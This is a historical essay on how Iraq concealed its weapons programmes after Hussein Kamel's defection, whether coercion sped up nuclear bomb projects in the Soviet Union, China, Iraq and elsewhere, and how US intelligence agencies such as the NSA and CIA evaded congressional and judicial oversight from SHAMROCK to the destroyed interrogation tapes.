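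Saddam's officials now had to assume that Kamel would tell the UN where the hidden papers were. A colonel in the Special Republican Guard, Walid al-Nasiri, moved them from a Baghdad safe house to a farm and was ordered to burn them. After nearly two days he had burned about a quarter. Then someone had the idea of blaming Kamel. Trucks took the remaining boxes by night to a chicken farm Kamel owned, and the men finished unloading at seven in the morning.

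Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who headed UNSCOM, was in Baghdad for talks. About an hour before he was due to leave, Iraqi officials told him they had found some documents he ought to see. The inspectors noticed pebbles in the dust on top of the boxes of documents, as if someone had just thrown dirt over them. According to Albright, Iraq disclosed more than 500,000 pages after the defection, along with 17 tonnes of special steel and enough carbon fibre for more than 1,000 centrifuges.

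### What Kamel told the inspectors

Ekeus, Maurizio Zifferero of the IAEA and UNSCOM's missile specialist Nikita Smidovich met Kamel in Amman on the evening of 22 August, with an interpreter from the king's court. They talked for about three hours, and Smidovich's notes survive as UNSCOM's *Note for the File*.

Kamel said that he had ordered the destruction of all chemical weapons, and that "biological, chemical, missile, nuclear were destroyed". He said that nothing remained of the biological weapons, that no missiles were left, and that no nuclear work was continuing. He was less clear about dates, saying first that the biological weapons were destroyed after the inspectors arrived, and then that they were destroyed before.

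Kamel also said that Iraq had kept blueprints for its nuclear work on microfiche, as well as the drawings and moulds for making missiles. He said the Special Republican Guard was hiding two Soviet missile launchers in the same place as computer disks on the nuclear programme, and that Qusay knew where. When Smidovich asked why anyone would keep launchers without missiles, Kamel said it was the first step back to production.

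Kamel disagreed with his former government on one subject, the crash programme of 1990, which it had just admitted. He denied that anyone had ordered it. He said Iraq had already decided to use the French fuel, but the centrifuges were not ready. As the minister in charge at the time, he had reason to play the programme down. He also called it a joke to hold him responsible for the concealment. Yet Saddam's secretary remembered him saying in 1991 that Iraq need not declare its biological weapons, and two scientists heard him promise a large audience in 1993 that the programmes would resume once the inspectors had gone.

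In February 1996 Kamel and his brother went home, supposedly with Saddam's promise of a pardon. The authorities put them under house arrest, and their wives, Saddam's daughters, divorced them within days. Their uncle, Ali Hasan al-Majid, came to the house with other members of the clan to restore the family's honour. Kamel, his brother, their father, their sister and her children died in the gunfight that followed. Asia Times' *Selective reading and choice friends* (2003) attributes the killings to Saddam's secret services instead. Saddam publicly approved of the killings, but said he would have stopped the attack if he had known about it, because "when I pardon, I mean it".

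### The testimony before the 2003 war

In October 2002 President George W. Bush told an audience in Cincinnati that the defection of Hussein Kamel, the head of Iraq's military industries, had forced the regime to admit making large amounts of anthrax and other biological agents. The following February Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Security Council that Iraq had admitted to making tons of VX, a nerve agent, only after inspectors obtained documents as a result of Kamel's defection. Both men used the episode to show how long Iraq had deceived the inspectors, but neither mentioned that Kamel had also told the UN that the weapons were gone.

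Newsweek reported this omission about three weeks before the invasion. Gilligan also reported it for BBC radio in *Iraq's most senior defector*, using a leaked copy of the interview notes.

There were real reasons to doubt Kamel. He had lied for years and wanted foreign support. He could know nothing about events after August 1995, and inspectors had left Iraq in December 1998, so his word could not show that Iraq had no weapons in 2003. But much of the case for war concerned weapons from before 1991 whose destruction Iraq could not prove, and Kamel had been responsible for those weapons. American officials could have quoted him in full and explained why they doubted him. Instead they cited what he said about Iraq concealing its weapons programmes and left out his statement that the weapons had been destroyed.

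Their intelligence agencies were telling them that the danger had grown since then. The main estimate, from October 2002, was that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme and could build a device by the end of the decade, according to the *Case Study* of Iraq by the American commission that later reviewed the intelligence. The Iraq Survey Group found that Saddam had ended the programme in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it.

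### Why Iraq could not prove that it had disarmed

After Kamel defected, Saddam ordered his officials to cooperate fully, but they kept acting as if they had something to hide, according to *Cheater's Dilemma*, the Belfer Center's introduction to a talk by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer. This was largely because of the people Saddam used to deal with the inspectors.

The Iraqi Intelligence Service, whose main job was catching spies, sent officers with every inspection convoy, officially as escorts. They also bugged hotel rooms, listened to the inspectors' calls and tried to recruit team members, all to learn which site came next. Officers of the Special Security Organization (SSO) escorted visits to sensitive sites, supposedly to speed up access. When one of them learned the destination, he warned the site in code by walkie-talkie, and a colleague there could keep the team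 outside until the staff had cleared the building.

Some of the papers that SSO officers hid from inspectors had nothing to do with weapons. Qusay told the officers to hide Saddam's orders, war plans, staff lists and anything about his family, and they took these papers home until the inspectors had left. An inspector who saw men carrying boxes out of a back door could not tell whether the boxes held missile designs or the names of Saddam's bodyguards.

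The National Monitoring Directorate likewise both enforced compliance and helped to remove evidence. It destroyed missile equipment that the military industry had rebuilt illegally, and the industry hid some purchases from it. In July 1998 inspectors at air force headquarters found a document on Iraq's use of chemical bombs against Iran, which contradicted Iraq's account of how many of the bombs it had destroyed. Officials took it back from them. The brigadier who had failed to hide it went to prison, and Saddam set up a committee under the directorate to purge the factories of papers about the old programmes. Some of those papers might have helped Iraq to account for its weapons.

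Scientists received contradictory orders, often under threat of death. In 1991 Kamel told the weapons industry to hide its papers and had a senior scientist keep a set of nuclear documents. From 1993 employees had to sign statements that they would obey the UN's rules, and from 1996 that they would hand over any weapons documents in their homes. The penalty for breaking these commitments was execution, but handing over documents meant admitting to having kept them. The former head of the centrifuge programme still had forbidden documents and components when the Americans arrived in 2003.

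Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, calls this a principal-agent problem, in which a ruler depends on subordinates whose interests differ from his and whom he cannot fully watch. She adds that Saddam faced a dilemma of his own, because admitting more gave the Security Council new reasons to keep the sanctions, while denying everything left them in place. A passage from Gudrun Harrer's book, reproduced in *Harrer on Iraqi WMD* (2020), gives the example of a carbon-fibre winding machine that the inspectors seemed to have forgotten. Declaring it would only have made them ask what else was missing. *Sanctions with Inspectors* puts more of the blame on Washington, which could not convince Baghdad that it would ever let the sanctions end.

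In 1997 the IAEA asked Iraq for proof that it had abandoned its nuclear weapons programme. According to the IAEA's *Quatrième rapport unifié du Directeur général de l'Agence internationale de l'énergie atomique* (1997), Iraqi officials denied that the intelligence service had bought anything for the programme. When inspectors showed them documents, they said its role had been so small that they had forgotten it. Iraq did produce a 62-page list of equipment that the nuclear programme had passed to the Special Republican Guard in 1991, about 70 per cent of which had later turned up. But the list did not cover equipment from the bomb designers or the centrifuge group.

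Iraq also claimed that Kamel had continued nuclear work after the 1991 war without the government's knowledge, and that it could say nothing about his aims. Pakistan would later blame A. Q. Khan in much the same way, but Khan was alive to retract his confession, whereas Iraq had killed the one man who might have confirmed or denied its account. By 1998 the IAEA had found no sign of a surviving weapons programme, but it warned that this did not prove there was none. Albright, who knew the programme better than most outsiders, still wrote in October 2002 of deep concern that Iraq was making steady progress towards nuclear weapons.

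## Did coercion make the weapons programmes faster?

The Soviet Union and Iraq both frightened their weapons scientists. The Soviet project tested a bomb in four years, while Iraq's had not made enough enriched uranium for one bomb when war stopped it after nearly ten years. The American project was faster than either, even though its contractors could tell the general in charge that his plan would probably fail. So fear alone does not make a programme fast, but it may have helped speed up the Soviet one.

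| Country | Full-scale effort begins | First test | Interval | Another defensible count | Main bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | September 1942, Groves takes over | July 1945 | 2 years 10 months | 3 years 9 months from October 1941, when Roosevelt backed the work | Plants to make uranium-235 and plutonium |
| Soviet Union | August 1945, decree 9887 | August 1949 | 4 years | 6 years 6 months from February 1943, when the State Defence Committee set up the project | Uranium ore |
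| China | January 1955, Mao's decision | October 1964 | 9 years 9 months | 4 years 2 months from August 1960, when the last Soviet advisers left | Enriched uranium and trained people |
| Pakistan | Early 1972, Bhutto's decision | May 1998 | 26 years | Perhaps 15 years to a bomb it could have tested | Enriched uranium |
| Iraq | 1981, Jafar's return | None | Over 9 years, unfinished | About 3 years 5 months from August 1987, when Kamel got his first enrichment group | Enriched uranium |

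The start dates are open to argument because physicists usually study the problem before a leader approves the work, and the money may come years later. According to a 1995 review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books, the Soviet crash programme took about as long as the Manhattan Project. That is roughly true if the American count starts in 1941, but the Soviets took fourteen months longer if it starts with Groves's appointment. Shamberg's *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (2001) dates the Soviet project from the decision of February 1943. Kurchatov's laboratory still had only 74 employees in April 1944, 25 of them scientists, so 1945 is the better date for the full-scale effort, though it leaves out more than two years of Kurchatov's work on his reactor design.

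Pakistan's first bomb is hard to date, because Pakistan did not test until India did in 1998. From 1990 the American president would no longer certify to Congress that Pakistan had no nuclear device, so Pakistan probably had a usable bomb at least eight years before its tests.

### Why the Soviet project took only four years

Stalin's decision to give the project first call on the economy probably mattered most. Beria, who was feared, took charge in December 1944 and soon moved the uranium mines to the police, but the rest of the project stayed small until Hiroshima in August 1945. It then grew enormously, still under Beria. Kurchatov was now told he could have anything he asked for. The First Chief Directorate took over a factory near Moscow and an engineering plant from the munitions industry, and a mining combine from the police.

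The Soviet project was severely short of uranium. In May 1945 Kurchatov's laboratory had seven tonnes of uranium oxide, but his first reactor would need 46 tonnes of uranium and the first production reactor 150. Soviet search teams found the rest in Germany. Khariton travelled there in the uniform of an NKVD colonel. Military counter-intelligence arrested a businessman for him, and the man said a large stock was in a town called Neustadt. About twenty German towns have that name, so Khariton and Kikoin had to work out which one he meant. Another team found nearly 100 tonnes at a factory north of Berlin. Groves's men had already removed 1,200 tonnes of ore from a salt mine in the future Soviet zone.

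Khariton said that the captured uranium saved the Soviet project a year, which is believable, since Soviet mines were producing very little in 1945. But the experimental reactor needed uranium first, and saving a year there would have brought the bomb forward by a year only if no other part of the project was further behind.

Espionage probably saved more time. Holloway writes that, on the best estimates, it saved the Soviet Union two to three years, and that the country could have built a bomb without it by 1951 or 1952. The Soviet physicists' own work supports this, since in September 1951 they tested a bomb of their own design that was lighter than their copy of the American one and about twice as powerful. The Smyth Report, an official American account of the Manhattan Project published in August 1945, also helped them choose between methods. Still, Khariton's team had to check everything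 Fuchs had supplied, because they could not be sure it was reliable.

The time saved by uranium and the time saved by espionage cannot be added together, because a bomb needs both a design and the plutonium made from that uranium. Neither saving came from frightening Soviet scientists, but the security services did collect both the uranium and the secrets. The project therefore benefited from having a spy chief at its head, apart from his power to arrest people.

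Shamberg, an economist who had worked in the Soviet system, thinks fear was a considerable part of Beria's method, but most of his examples are officials. Ministers had to report to the Special Committee on how their industries were filling the project's orders, and they did everything they could to avoid punishment. Even Kapitsa, in his letter attacking Beria, called him very energetic and good at telling what was important. Khariton praised Beria as a manager decades later, when he had no reason to flatter him.

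The physicists gave motives other than fear. Sakharov wrote in 1988 that he and his colleagues had believed the bomb was absolutely necessary for a balance in the world. By then he had been a dissident for twenty years and had little reason to make the project look better, though people who survived Stalin may prefer to remember patriotism rather than fear. Holloway judges that "the apparatus of the police state fused with the physics community" and that the physicists kept their autonomy inside the project.

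The project also protected physicists from persecution. After the war, Marxist philosophers attacked modern physics, as others had attacked genetics, and the leadership stopped them because it needed the physicists. When Stalin had a group of mostly Jewish doctors arrested in 1952, the police left alone the Jewish physicists who worked on the project.

### Could a powerful civilian have done the same?

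The best argument for coercion is that it supplied labour. Uranium ore was the bottleneck, and volunteers would not go to the Central Asian mines. A rich, undamaged country could have raised wages until they did, but that would have been much slower in the Soviet Union of 1945, which was short of food and housing. Using prisoners probably saved the project months, but it caused terrible suffering. A civilian in charge could still have asked Stalin for soldiers, who did much of the building anyway.

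Overcoming resistance from the ministries probably did not require a police chief. Zhou Enlai did it in China with a committee of vice-premiers and ministers. Groves got the highest priority for materials with a letter and a threat to take the matter to the White House. Like Beria, both men had the backing of their country's leader, and no factory manager would have gained much by defying them.

Molotov is the obvious counterexample, because he was a very powerful civilian and the project hardly grew under him. Khariton later wrote that Molotov's leadership was ineffective and that Kurchatov was openly dissatisfied with it. But Molotov supervised the project while the country was fighting for survival, and until Hiroshima, Beria did little better except in uranium mining.

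Coercion did not always speed up decisions. Beria left his physicists' hydrogen bomb proposal waiting for months, then rushed through the decrees after Truman's announcement. He was quick when he knew what Stalin wanted. In 1955 an ordinary ministry, whose chief had no police force, tested a much better hydrogen bomb than the one developed under Beria.

My reading of this evidence would be too strong if it claimed that fear did nothing.

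 Fear probably saved some months, mostly on labour and on deliveries from reluctant industries, but nobody has measured it.

### Hymans on why frightened programmes slow down

The political scientist Jacques Hymans argues in *Botching the Bomb* (2012) that coercion usually makes weapons programmes slower. He sets out to explain why later nuclear projects took longer than earlier ones, even though nuclear technology had spread. All seven countries that began dedicated nuclear weapons projects before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Ten countries have begun projects since, and only three had succeeded by 2012, after about 17 years on average.

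His explanation is that a bomb needs thousands of skilled people who care about the work, share what they know and report problems, and that they do this when their managers respect their professional judgement. Rulers who rely on greed and fear drive out that commitment, and staff learn to avoid attention and blame each other. *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013) summarises the two kinds of state in his theory. In "legal-rational" states, rules and professional standards protect technical staff from meddling leaders. In "neo-patrimonial" states, staff have no such protection, and their careers depend on personal loyalty to the ruler.

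Iraq is his clearest case. In 1987 Hussein Kamel asked Mahdi Obeidi how long the first centrifuge would take. Obeidi thought it would take two years but was afraid to say so, and told him one. Kamel gave him 45 days. In the rush, the expensive rotor cracked on its first test run. Kamel needed an honest estimate, and his threats had kept Obeidi from giving one. The Soviet deadlines of 1946 were also unrealistic, but Beria told Stalin that the project would miss them, and the work went on.

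Kamel was not the only cause of Iraq's failure, though. Jafar's group was outside his control until late 1988 and had made no useful amount of enriched uranium in seven years. The centrifuge team, which Kamel bullied, made steady progress with German help. The Washington Institute estimated that Iraq would have had a small arsenal by the mid-1990s, which would mean the programme was slow but not collapsing. Hymans thinks it had already collapsed from within. The war makes it impossible to know which view is right.

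War on the Rocks' *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* offers a related explanation that puts less weight on scientists' morale. Dictators who rule through personal loyalty weaken formal state institutions to keep power, and then lack the means to manage a complex project. This better explains the contrast with Stalin, who terrorised his officials but had a planning agency, industrial ministries and a large school of physicists for Beria to command, far more than Kamel had.

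The Soviet Union is hard for Hymans's theory to explain, because careers under Stalin were unusually dependent on the ruler's favour. Hymans follows the political scientist Samuel Huntington in treating Soviet communism as a variation on the bureaucratic western European state. He may be right, but the argument risks being circular if the main evidence that a bureaucracy was professional is that it built a bomb.

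Pakistan fits the pattern of a slow project in a state with weak institutions, but its engineers also had to buy parts through front companies because foreign governments restricted their export. Hymans says that export controls became a formidable obstacle only in the 1990s, though Khan's purchasing methods suggest that they slowed Pakistan well before that. In the roundtable, Matthew Fuhrmann wanted Hymans to pay closer attention to rival explanations, and Gaurav Kampani was not convinced that meddling leaders caused the failures.

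### China: protection or terror?

Hymans says that the Chinese programme did badly when Mao dominated the party and well when the party could restrain him. The dates mostly fit. The impossible satellite promise of 1958 was made during the Great Leap Forward, the first bomb came three years after the leaders began to protect weapons scientists, and the Cultural Revolution delayed the satellite.

The evidence for the bombs themselves is weaker. The purge at Factory 221 came too late to affect them. The recovery after 1961 also had other causes, including the end of the famine and what the Chinese had learned from Soviet advisers. The hydrogen bomb test of June 1967 came a year into the Cultural Revolution, though most of the work was probably done by then.

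Still, nothing in the Chinese record suggests that terror made anyone work faster. Zhou and Nie Rongzhen spent much of their effort shielding the scientists from it, which they would hardly have done if they had thought it useful. Protection probably explains more of China's success than terror does, and the priority Mao gave the programme explains more than either.

### What secrecy costs

Police control also brings secrecy, and the economic historian Mark Harrison has tried to measure the harm this does. He argues that a state needs some secrecy to act decisively, but that beyond a certain point more secrecy makes it less capable. A ruler may knowingly go past that point, because secrecy also protects him from rivals and critics. Åslund (2023), reviewing Harrison's later book, accepts that too much secrecy is harmful but doubts that a little is useful, since the Nordic countries are very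 open and have very capable governments. But those countries still keep military secrets, so the objection matters less for weapons.

In *Secrecy and State Capacity*, Harrison (2017) draws mainly on the archive of the KGB in Soviet Lithuania. He categorised 1,003 of its management files from 1954 to 1982 and found that 34 per cent were records for keeping track of secret papers. Those records were also secret, so officers had to keep track of them too. He warns that the archive may not reflect how officers spent their time, and that other departments may have been different. If a third is roughly right, it is about ten times his estimate for the American government in 2010.

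A law of June 1947 shows more directly how coercion could slow work. It threatened officials with severe punishment for revealing state secrets, even by accident. The existence of each labour camp was a secret, so a camp commandant could not legally tell a supplier, the railway or the bank where his camp was. Officials spent years writing anxious letters and holding meetings without finding a solution, and camp business slowed until people found ways round the law. Many of the people who had to follow the rules for handling "secret" papers could not read them, because the rules were classified "top secret".

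Harrison's *Secret Leviathan* describes how the Soviet interior ministry refused in 1948 to tell the finance ministry how many prisoners it was supposed to pay for. By the 1980s the Soviet leaders did not know what they were spending on defence. In 1989 Gorbachev announced a figure of 77.3 billion roubles, nearly four times the one previously published, and foreign experts still thought it was too low.

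Harrison did not measure these burdens in the atomic project, which may have avoided some of them because it had its own bank account and could ignore most outside requests for information. But the camps supplied its builders, so the 1947 law probably affected it while the plutonium plant was being built. The project also duplicated work, as when Kurchatov's colleagues repeated calculations he had already read in stolen papers. The leaders did not even trust their typists. According to Shamberg, someone wrote the words about the atomic bomb into decree 9887 by hand.

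Fomin, an economist in Novosibirsk, rejects Harrison's account of Soviet secrecy in *The myth of Leviathan* (2024) and argues that the threat of war caused it. Soviet statistics were fairly open in the 1920s, became secret as military spending rose after Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, and opened up a little from 1957, once the country had nuclear missiles. Britain and Germany also hid economic data during the war. Fomin thinks secrecy served the bomb project well, because the 1949 test surprised Western analysts, who he says had expected a Soviet bomb between 1960 and 1965. That exaggerates the surprise, since in July 1949 the CIA thought mid-1953 the most likely date.

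Fomin is right about the timing, and the threat of war surely explains part of the secrecy. It does not explain why the state hid famines, or the mass shootings of 1937 and 1938. He answers that the political trials of those years were public, but most of the victims never had a public trial. Above all, his argument is about motives, while Harrison measures the burden of secrecy, and a state has to do the paperwork even when its reasons for secrecy are good.

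### Russia's hypersonic weapons scientists

Recent treason cases in Russia are evidence of what a security service can do to a programme that already works. In March 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented new hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre in flight. From 2022 the FSB, the KGB's main successor inside Russia, arrested three specialists in high-speed flight from the Khristianovich Institute of Theoretical and Applied Mechanics in Novosibirsk on treason charges: Anatoly Maslov, Valery Zvegintsev and the institute's director, Alexander Shiplyuk. After closed trials, courts sentenced Maslov to 14 years in May 2024 and Shiplyuk to 15 years that September.

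In May 2023 their colleagues wrote in an open letter that the three men had given talks and published papers abroad, as scientists are expected to do, and that the institute had repeatedly checked the material and found no secrets. They said that any article or report could now lead to a treason charge, and that they no longer understood how to do their jobs. They also said that the best students were refusing to join the institute and that young researchers were leaving science.

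The colleagues were defending their friends and their institute, and outsiders cannot check the evidence from a closed trial. The arrests also came too late to delay the weapons Putin had already announced. If the letter is accurate, the arrests will harm work on the next generation of weapons, because fewer people will learn the subject and those who do will avoid foreign colleagues.

Beria had to deliver a bomb, so he had a reason to keep useful physicists such as Lev Altshuler at work. The FSB does not have to deliver missiles, and its officers can win promotion for catching a traitor but lose nothing if an institute falls behind.

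## How US intelligence agencies have escaped oversight

American intelligence agencies answer to an elected president, Congress and judges, whereas no court or legislature in Russia can make the FSB explain an arrest. The American record therefore shows how well such checks work. Since 1945 the agencies have hidden serious abuses, some of them crimes. The cases we know about stayed hidden from the public for between two years and half a century.

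### The oversight system

Until the mid-1970s the agencies dealt with a handful of senior members of Congress, who asked few questions. In December 1974 The New York Times reported that the CIA had spied on Americans who opposed the Vietnam War, although its founding law gave it no police powers at home. The next month the Senate set up a committee of inquiry under Frank Church, a Democrat from Idaho. Most of today's oversight system dates from that inquiry or from a later scandal.

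| Body | Set up | What prompted it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate and House intelligence committees | 1976 and 1977 | Church's inquiry and a similar one in the House | Question the agencies in secret and authorise their budgets |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | 1978 | Wiretapping without warrants | Approve or refuse surveillance for foreign intelligence |
| Inspectors general | 1978 in the first departments, 1989 for an independent one at the CIA | Watergate, then the secret arms sales to Iran | Investigate their own agency and report to Congress |
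| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) | 2004, independent from 2007 | New powers after the attacks of 11 September 2001 | Read classified material on counterterrorism and publish reports |

The surveillance court hears only the government's side. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026), officials normally have to show the court probable cause that a target is a foreign power or its agent. Since 1980 the law has required the agencies to keep the two congressional intelligence committees "fully and currently informed", almost the same words Congress used for the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946. But the president may limit notice of the most sensitive covert operations to eight legislators, the party leaders in each chamber and the top two members of each committee.

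### SHAMROCK

In August 1945, as wartime censorship ended, Army codebreakers asked the three companies that carried most of America's international telegrams to keep handing over copies. The companies knew that this was probably illegal. In 1947 the defence secretary, James Forrestal, assured them that the Truman administration would not prosecute, and his successor repeated the promise in 1949. According to the Church Committee, the companies never sought such an assurance again.

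Truman created the National Security Agency (NSA) in 1952 to intercept foreign communications, and it now also helps test AI models. It inherited the arrangement, which was code-named SHAMROCK. Couriers took the telegrams to its headquarters in Maryland. In the 1960s the companies began to store messages on magnetic tape, which let the agency search them by computer for names on a watch list. By the early 1970s its analysts were reviewing about 150,000 telegrams a month.

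The FBI, the CIA and other agencies supplied the names for the NSA's watch list. Between 1967 and 1973 it included more than a thousand Americans, among them Martin Luther King and, as later declassification showed, Frank Church himself. The NSA sent out the resulting reports without its name on them. An internal NSA history cites one of the agency's lawyers, who thought the people involved seemed to know the work was "disreputable if not outright illegal".

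At the NSA, only the director, his deputy and one manager had continuing responsibility for SHAMROCK, and they put little on paper. In *Unlucky SHAMROCK*, Snider describes investigating it as a young lawyer on Church's staff. His first lead was a mention, in papers from another inquiry, of a New York office that the CIA had provided for the NSA to copy telegrams. The NSA resisted his questions until newspapers reported the story.

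The defence secretary ended SHAMROCK in May 1975, while Church's committee was investigating. President Ford's administration asked Church not to make the program public, but he disclosed it that November. The committee called it "probably the largest governmental interception program affecting Americans ever undertaken". Congress still had trouble finding out basic facts about the NSA. The Committee on Government Operations' *Interception of International Telecommunications by the National Security Agency* could give only unofficial estimates that the agency had upwards of 120,000 people and spent as much as $15 billion a year.

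### MKULTRA

In April 1953 the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, approved MKULTRA, a programme to find drugs and other methods for controlling people's behaviour. The agency feared that the Soviet Union and China already had such methods. Sidney Gottlieb, a chemist, ran the programme, which grew to 149 subprojects. The CIA paid for work at about 80 universities, hospitals, prisons and companies, often through front organisations, so many of the researchers did not know the agency was funding them.

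Some of the subjects did not know they were part of an experiment. CIA officers lured strangers to apartments in New York and San Francisco and gave them LSD. In November 1953 Gottlieb's group slipped the drug to several Army scientists at a retreat. One of them, Frank Olson, fell to his death from a New York hotel window nine days later. His family learned about the LSD in 1975, when a presidential commission mentioned the death without naming him.

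CIA director Allen Dulles exempted MKULTRA from the agency's normal financial controls. In 1963 the CIA's inspector general discovered that the program was running tests on unwitting people and objected, and the agency suspended the tests. But he reported to the director, and nobody told Congress.

In January 1973, shortly before he left office, CIA director Richard Helms ordered the MKULTRA files destroyed. He later said he wanted to protect the outside researchers from embarrassment. The Church Committee therefore had little to work with. In 1977 an agency employee answering a Freedom of Information Act request found seven boxes that had survived because the budget staff had stored them separately. They held mostly financial records, which show what the agency paid for but seldom what happened to the people in the experiments. If MKULTRA had escaped accountants as completely as A. Q. Khan's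 laboratory did, there might be almost no record of it.

In 1976 President Ford banned intelligence agencies from testing drugs on people without their informed consent. But in 1985 the Supreme Court allowed the CIA to keep the names of MKULTRA's researchers secret.

### Radiation experiments

Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the American bomb project injected plutonium into 18 hospital patients to learn how fast the body gets rid of it, so that they could set safety limits for plant workers. The existence of plutonium was a secret when they began. There is evidence that one patient gave some kind of consent, but none for the other 17.

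The Army ran the project when the injections started, but the last took place in July 1947, under the new civilian Atomic Energy Commission. That April, an officer at the commission had ordered that no document be released that mentioned human experiments and "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". The commission's general manager also wrote a rule in 1947 that patients must consent, but few of the researchers seem to have received it. Many of the scientists had campaigned for civilian control, but it did not end the secrecy or the experiments.

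From 1960 to 1971 the Defense Department also funded experiments by a Cincinnati doctor who gave whole-body radiation to about 90 cancer patients. It wanted to learn how radiation would affect soldiers.

A House subcommittee published a report on some of this in 1986, but few people noticed. In November 1993 Eileen Welsome, a reporter at the Albuquerque Tribune, named several of the plutonium patients and told their stories. The energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, opened her department's records within weeks, and President Clinton appointed an advisory committee to investigate.

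The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments counted nearly 4,000 radiation experiments that the government sponsored between 1944 and 1974, and judged that most used small tracer doses that were unlikely to hurt anyone. It could not determine whether the CIA had done similar experiments, because Richard Helms, a former CIA director, had ordered the files destroyed. Clinton apologised in 1995, and the next year the government paid $4.8 million to settle the claims of twelve victims, nearly all of whom had died.

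### Surveillance without warrants after 2001

Three weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to collect Americans' international calls and emails without a court order if it suspected that one side had links to al-Qaeda. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978, which followed from Church's inquiry, had made wiretapping of this kind a crime. The agency also collected records of who had contacted whom for a vast number of Americans who were not suspected of anything.

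The Justice Department's legal justification for the NSA's warrantless surveillance after 9/11 came from one lawyer, John Yoo, who argued that the president's wartime powers overrode the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Only the presiding judge of the eleven-member surveillance court knew about the programme. In 2004 Yoo's successors concluded that part of it was illegal, and the acting attorney general, James Comey, refused to sign its renewal. Two White House officials then asked the attorney general, John Ashcroft, to sign it from his hospital bed, but he also refused. President Bush renewed the programme anyway, and changed it only when Comey and the head of the FBI were ready to resign.

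The New York Times revealed the NSA's wiretapping in December 2005, after holding the story for about a year at the government's request. In 2006 a federal judge ruled the programme unconstitutional. But the list of targets was secret, so the people suing could not prove that the NSA had spied on them, and an appeals court threw out the case.

In 2008 Congress passed a law that codified parts of the secret Stellarwind programme, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). Section 702 of the law lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies. The surveillance court approves the general procedures once a year instead of approving each target. The law also gave the companies that had helped protection from lawsuits. The collection of phone records stayed secret until June 2013,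 when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked the documents.

### The interrogation tapes and the search of Senate computers

In 2002 CIA officers at a secret prison in Thailand videotaped their interrogations of two al-Qaeda suspects. Twelve of the 92 tapes showed methods such as waterboarding, which makes the prisoner feel that he is drowning. White House lawyers and the agency's director, Porter Goss, advised against destroying the tapes. In November 2005 Jose Rodriguez, the head of the agency's secret operations, had them destroyed without asking Goss or telling the agency's top lawyer.

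The New York Times reported the destruction of the tapes in December 2007. A special prosecutor investigated for almost three years and brought no charges over it. The CIA offered the Senate Intelligence Committee its written cables about the interrogations as a substitute, and what the staff read was bad enough that the committee voted in 2009 for a full investigation. Rodriguez destroyed the tapes to protect his officers, but this led to the inquiry that did most to expose them.

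The committee's staff had to work in a building leased by the CIA, on computers it had set up. In 2010 hundreds of documents disappeared from their files, and the agency eventually admitted removing them. The staff also found drafts of an internal CIA review that agreed with some of their harshest conclusions. In January 2014 the agency searched their part of the network to find out how they had got the drafts. One of its lawyers, whose name appears more than 1,600 times in the committee's study, then asked the Justice Department to investigate the Senate staff.

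Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, told the Senate about the search that March. John Brennan, the CIA's director, denied that his agency had hacked the staff's computers. In July the CIA's inspector general found that five employees had improperly gained access to the computers, and Brennan apologised. A board he appointed recommended that none of the five be punished. The committee published a summary of about 500 pages in December 2014, but the full study, more than 6,000 pages long, is still secret.

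### Keeping overseers in the dark

Compartmentalisation kept Soviet physicists from seeing the whole of their project, and in Washington it also kept out the people whose job was to check whether secret work was legal. The White House decided who could know about Stellarwind, the NSA's warrantless surveillance programme. The vice-president's lawyer, David Addington, refused to let the NSA's own lawyers and inspector general read the legal opinion that supposedly authorised it.

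The law on briefing legislators also weakened oversight. In October 2001 the administration told only the four leaders of the intelligence committees about its warrantless surveillance, and they could not discuss it with colleagues, staff or lawyers. One of their successors, Senator Jay Rockefeller, wrote to the vice-president by hand in July 2003 that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not evaluate the programme. He kept a sealed copy because he had no other way to show that he had objected. The CIA did not brief the full Senate intelligence committee on its interrogation programme until 6 September 2006, the day Bush announced it to the public.

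These restricted briefings let an agency say afterwards that Congress knew. Legislators also had options they did not use, such as refusing to vote for the intelligence budget. Several later disagreed with the CIA about what its officers had told them, and there were no transcripts to settle the dispute.

Secret legal opinions protected officials. Two Justice Department memos of August 2002 approved waterboarding, and the special prosecutor did not pursue anyone who had acted in good faith within the department's advice. The surveillance court also interpreted the law in secret. In 2006, after hearing only the government's side, it accepted that the phone records of nearly everyone in the country could be "relevant" to terrorism investigations. In 2015, after Snowden's leak, a federal appeals court heard from opponents too and found that Congress had never authorised collecting these records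 in bulk.

Agencies' control of their own records has done the most lasting damage to oversight, because a new government can withdraw a legal opinion but cannot recover a destroyed file. Officials in the position of Helms or Rodriguez have an incentive to destroy evidence early, since neither was punished for it. In 2016 it emerged that the CIA inspector general's office had also deleted its copy of the Senate study, by mistake.

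Some of this secrecy had a legitimate purpose, since a public debate in 2001 about how the NSA was tracking al-Qaeda would have helped al-Qaeda. But the need to hide these methods from al-Qaeda was a poor reason to withhold them from the NSA's own inspector general.

### What exposure changed

The best defence of the US system is that it corrected itself, though slowly. Congress changed the law, a president apologised, and anyone can read the reports. The authoritarian weapons programmes did not correct themselves in these ways. The Soviet state did not tell the villagers on the Techa what was in their river, and the museum at China's Factory 221 leaves out the purge.

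| Case | Years until wide publicity | What brought it out | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAMROCK | 30 | Senate inquiry and press | Surveillance law and court of 1978 |
| MKULTRA | 22 | Presidential commission, then a records request | Ban on drug tests without consent, 1976 |
| Plutonium injections | 48 | Newspaper reporter | Apology and compensation |
| Stellarwind wiretapping | 4 | Newspaper | Laws of 2007 and 2008, which allowed much of it |
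| Interrogation tapes | 2 | Newspaper | Senate study, limits on interrogation methods in 2015 |

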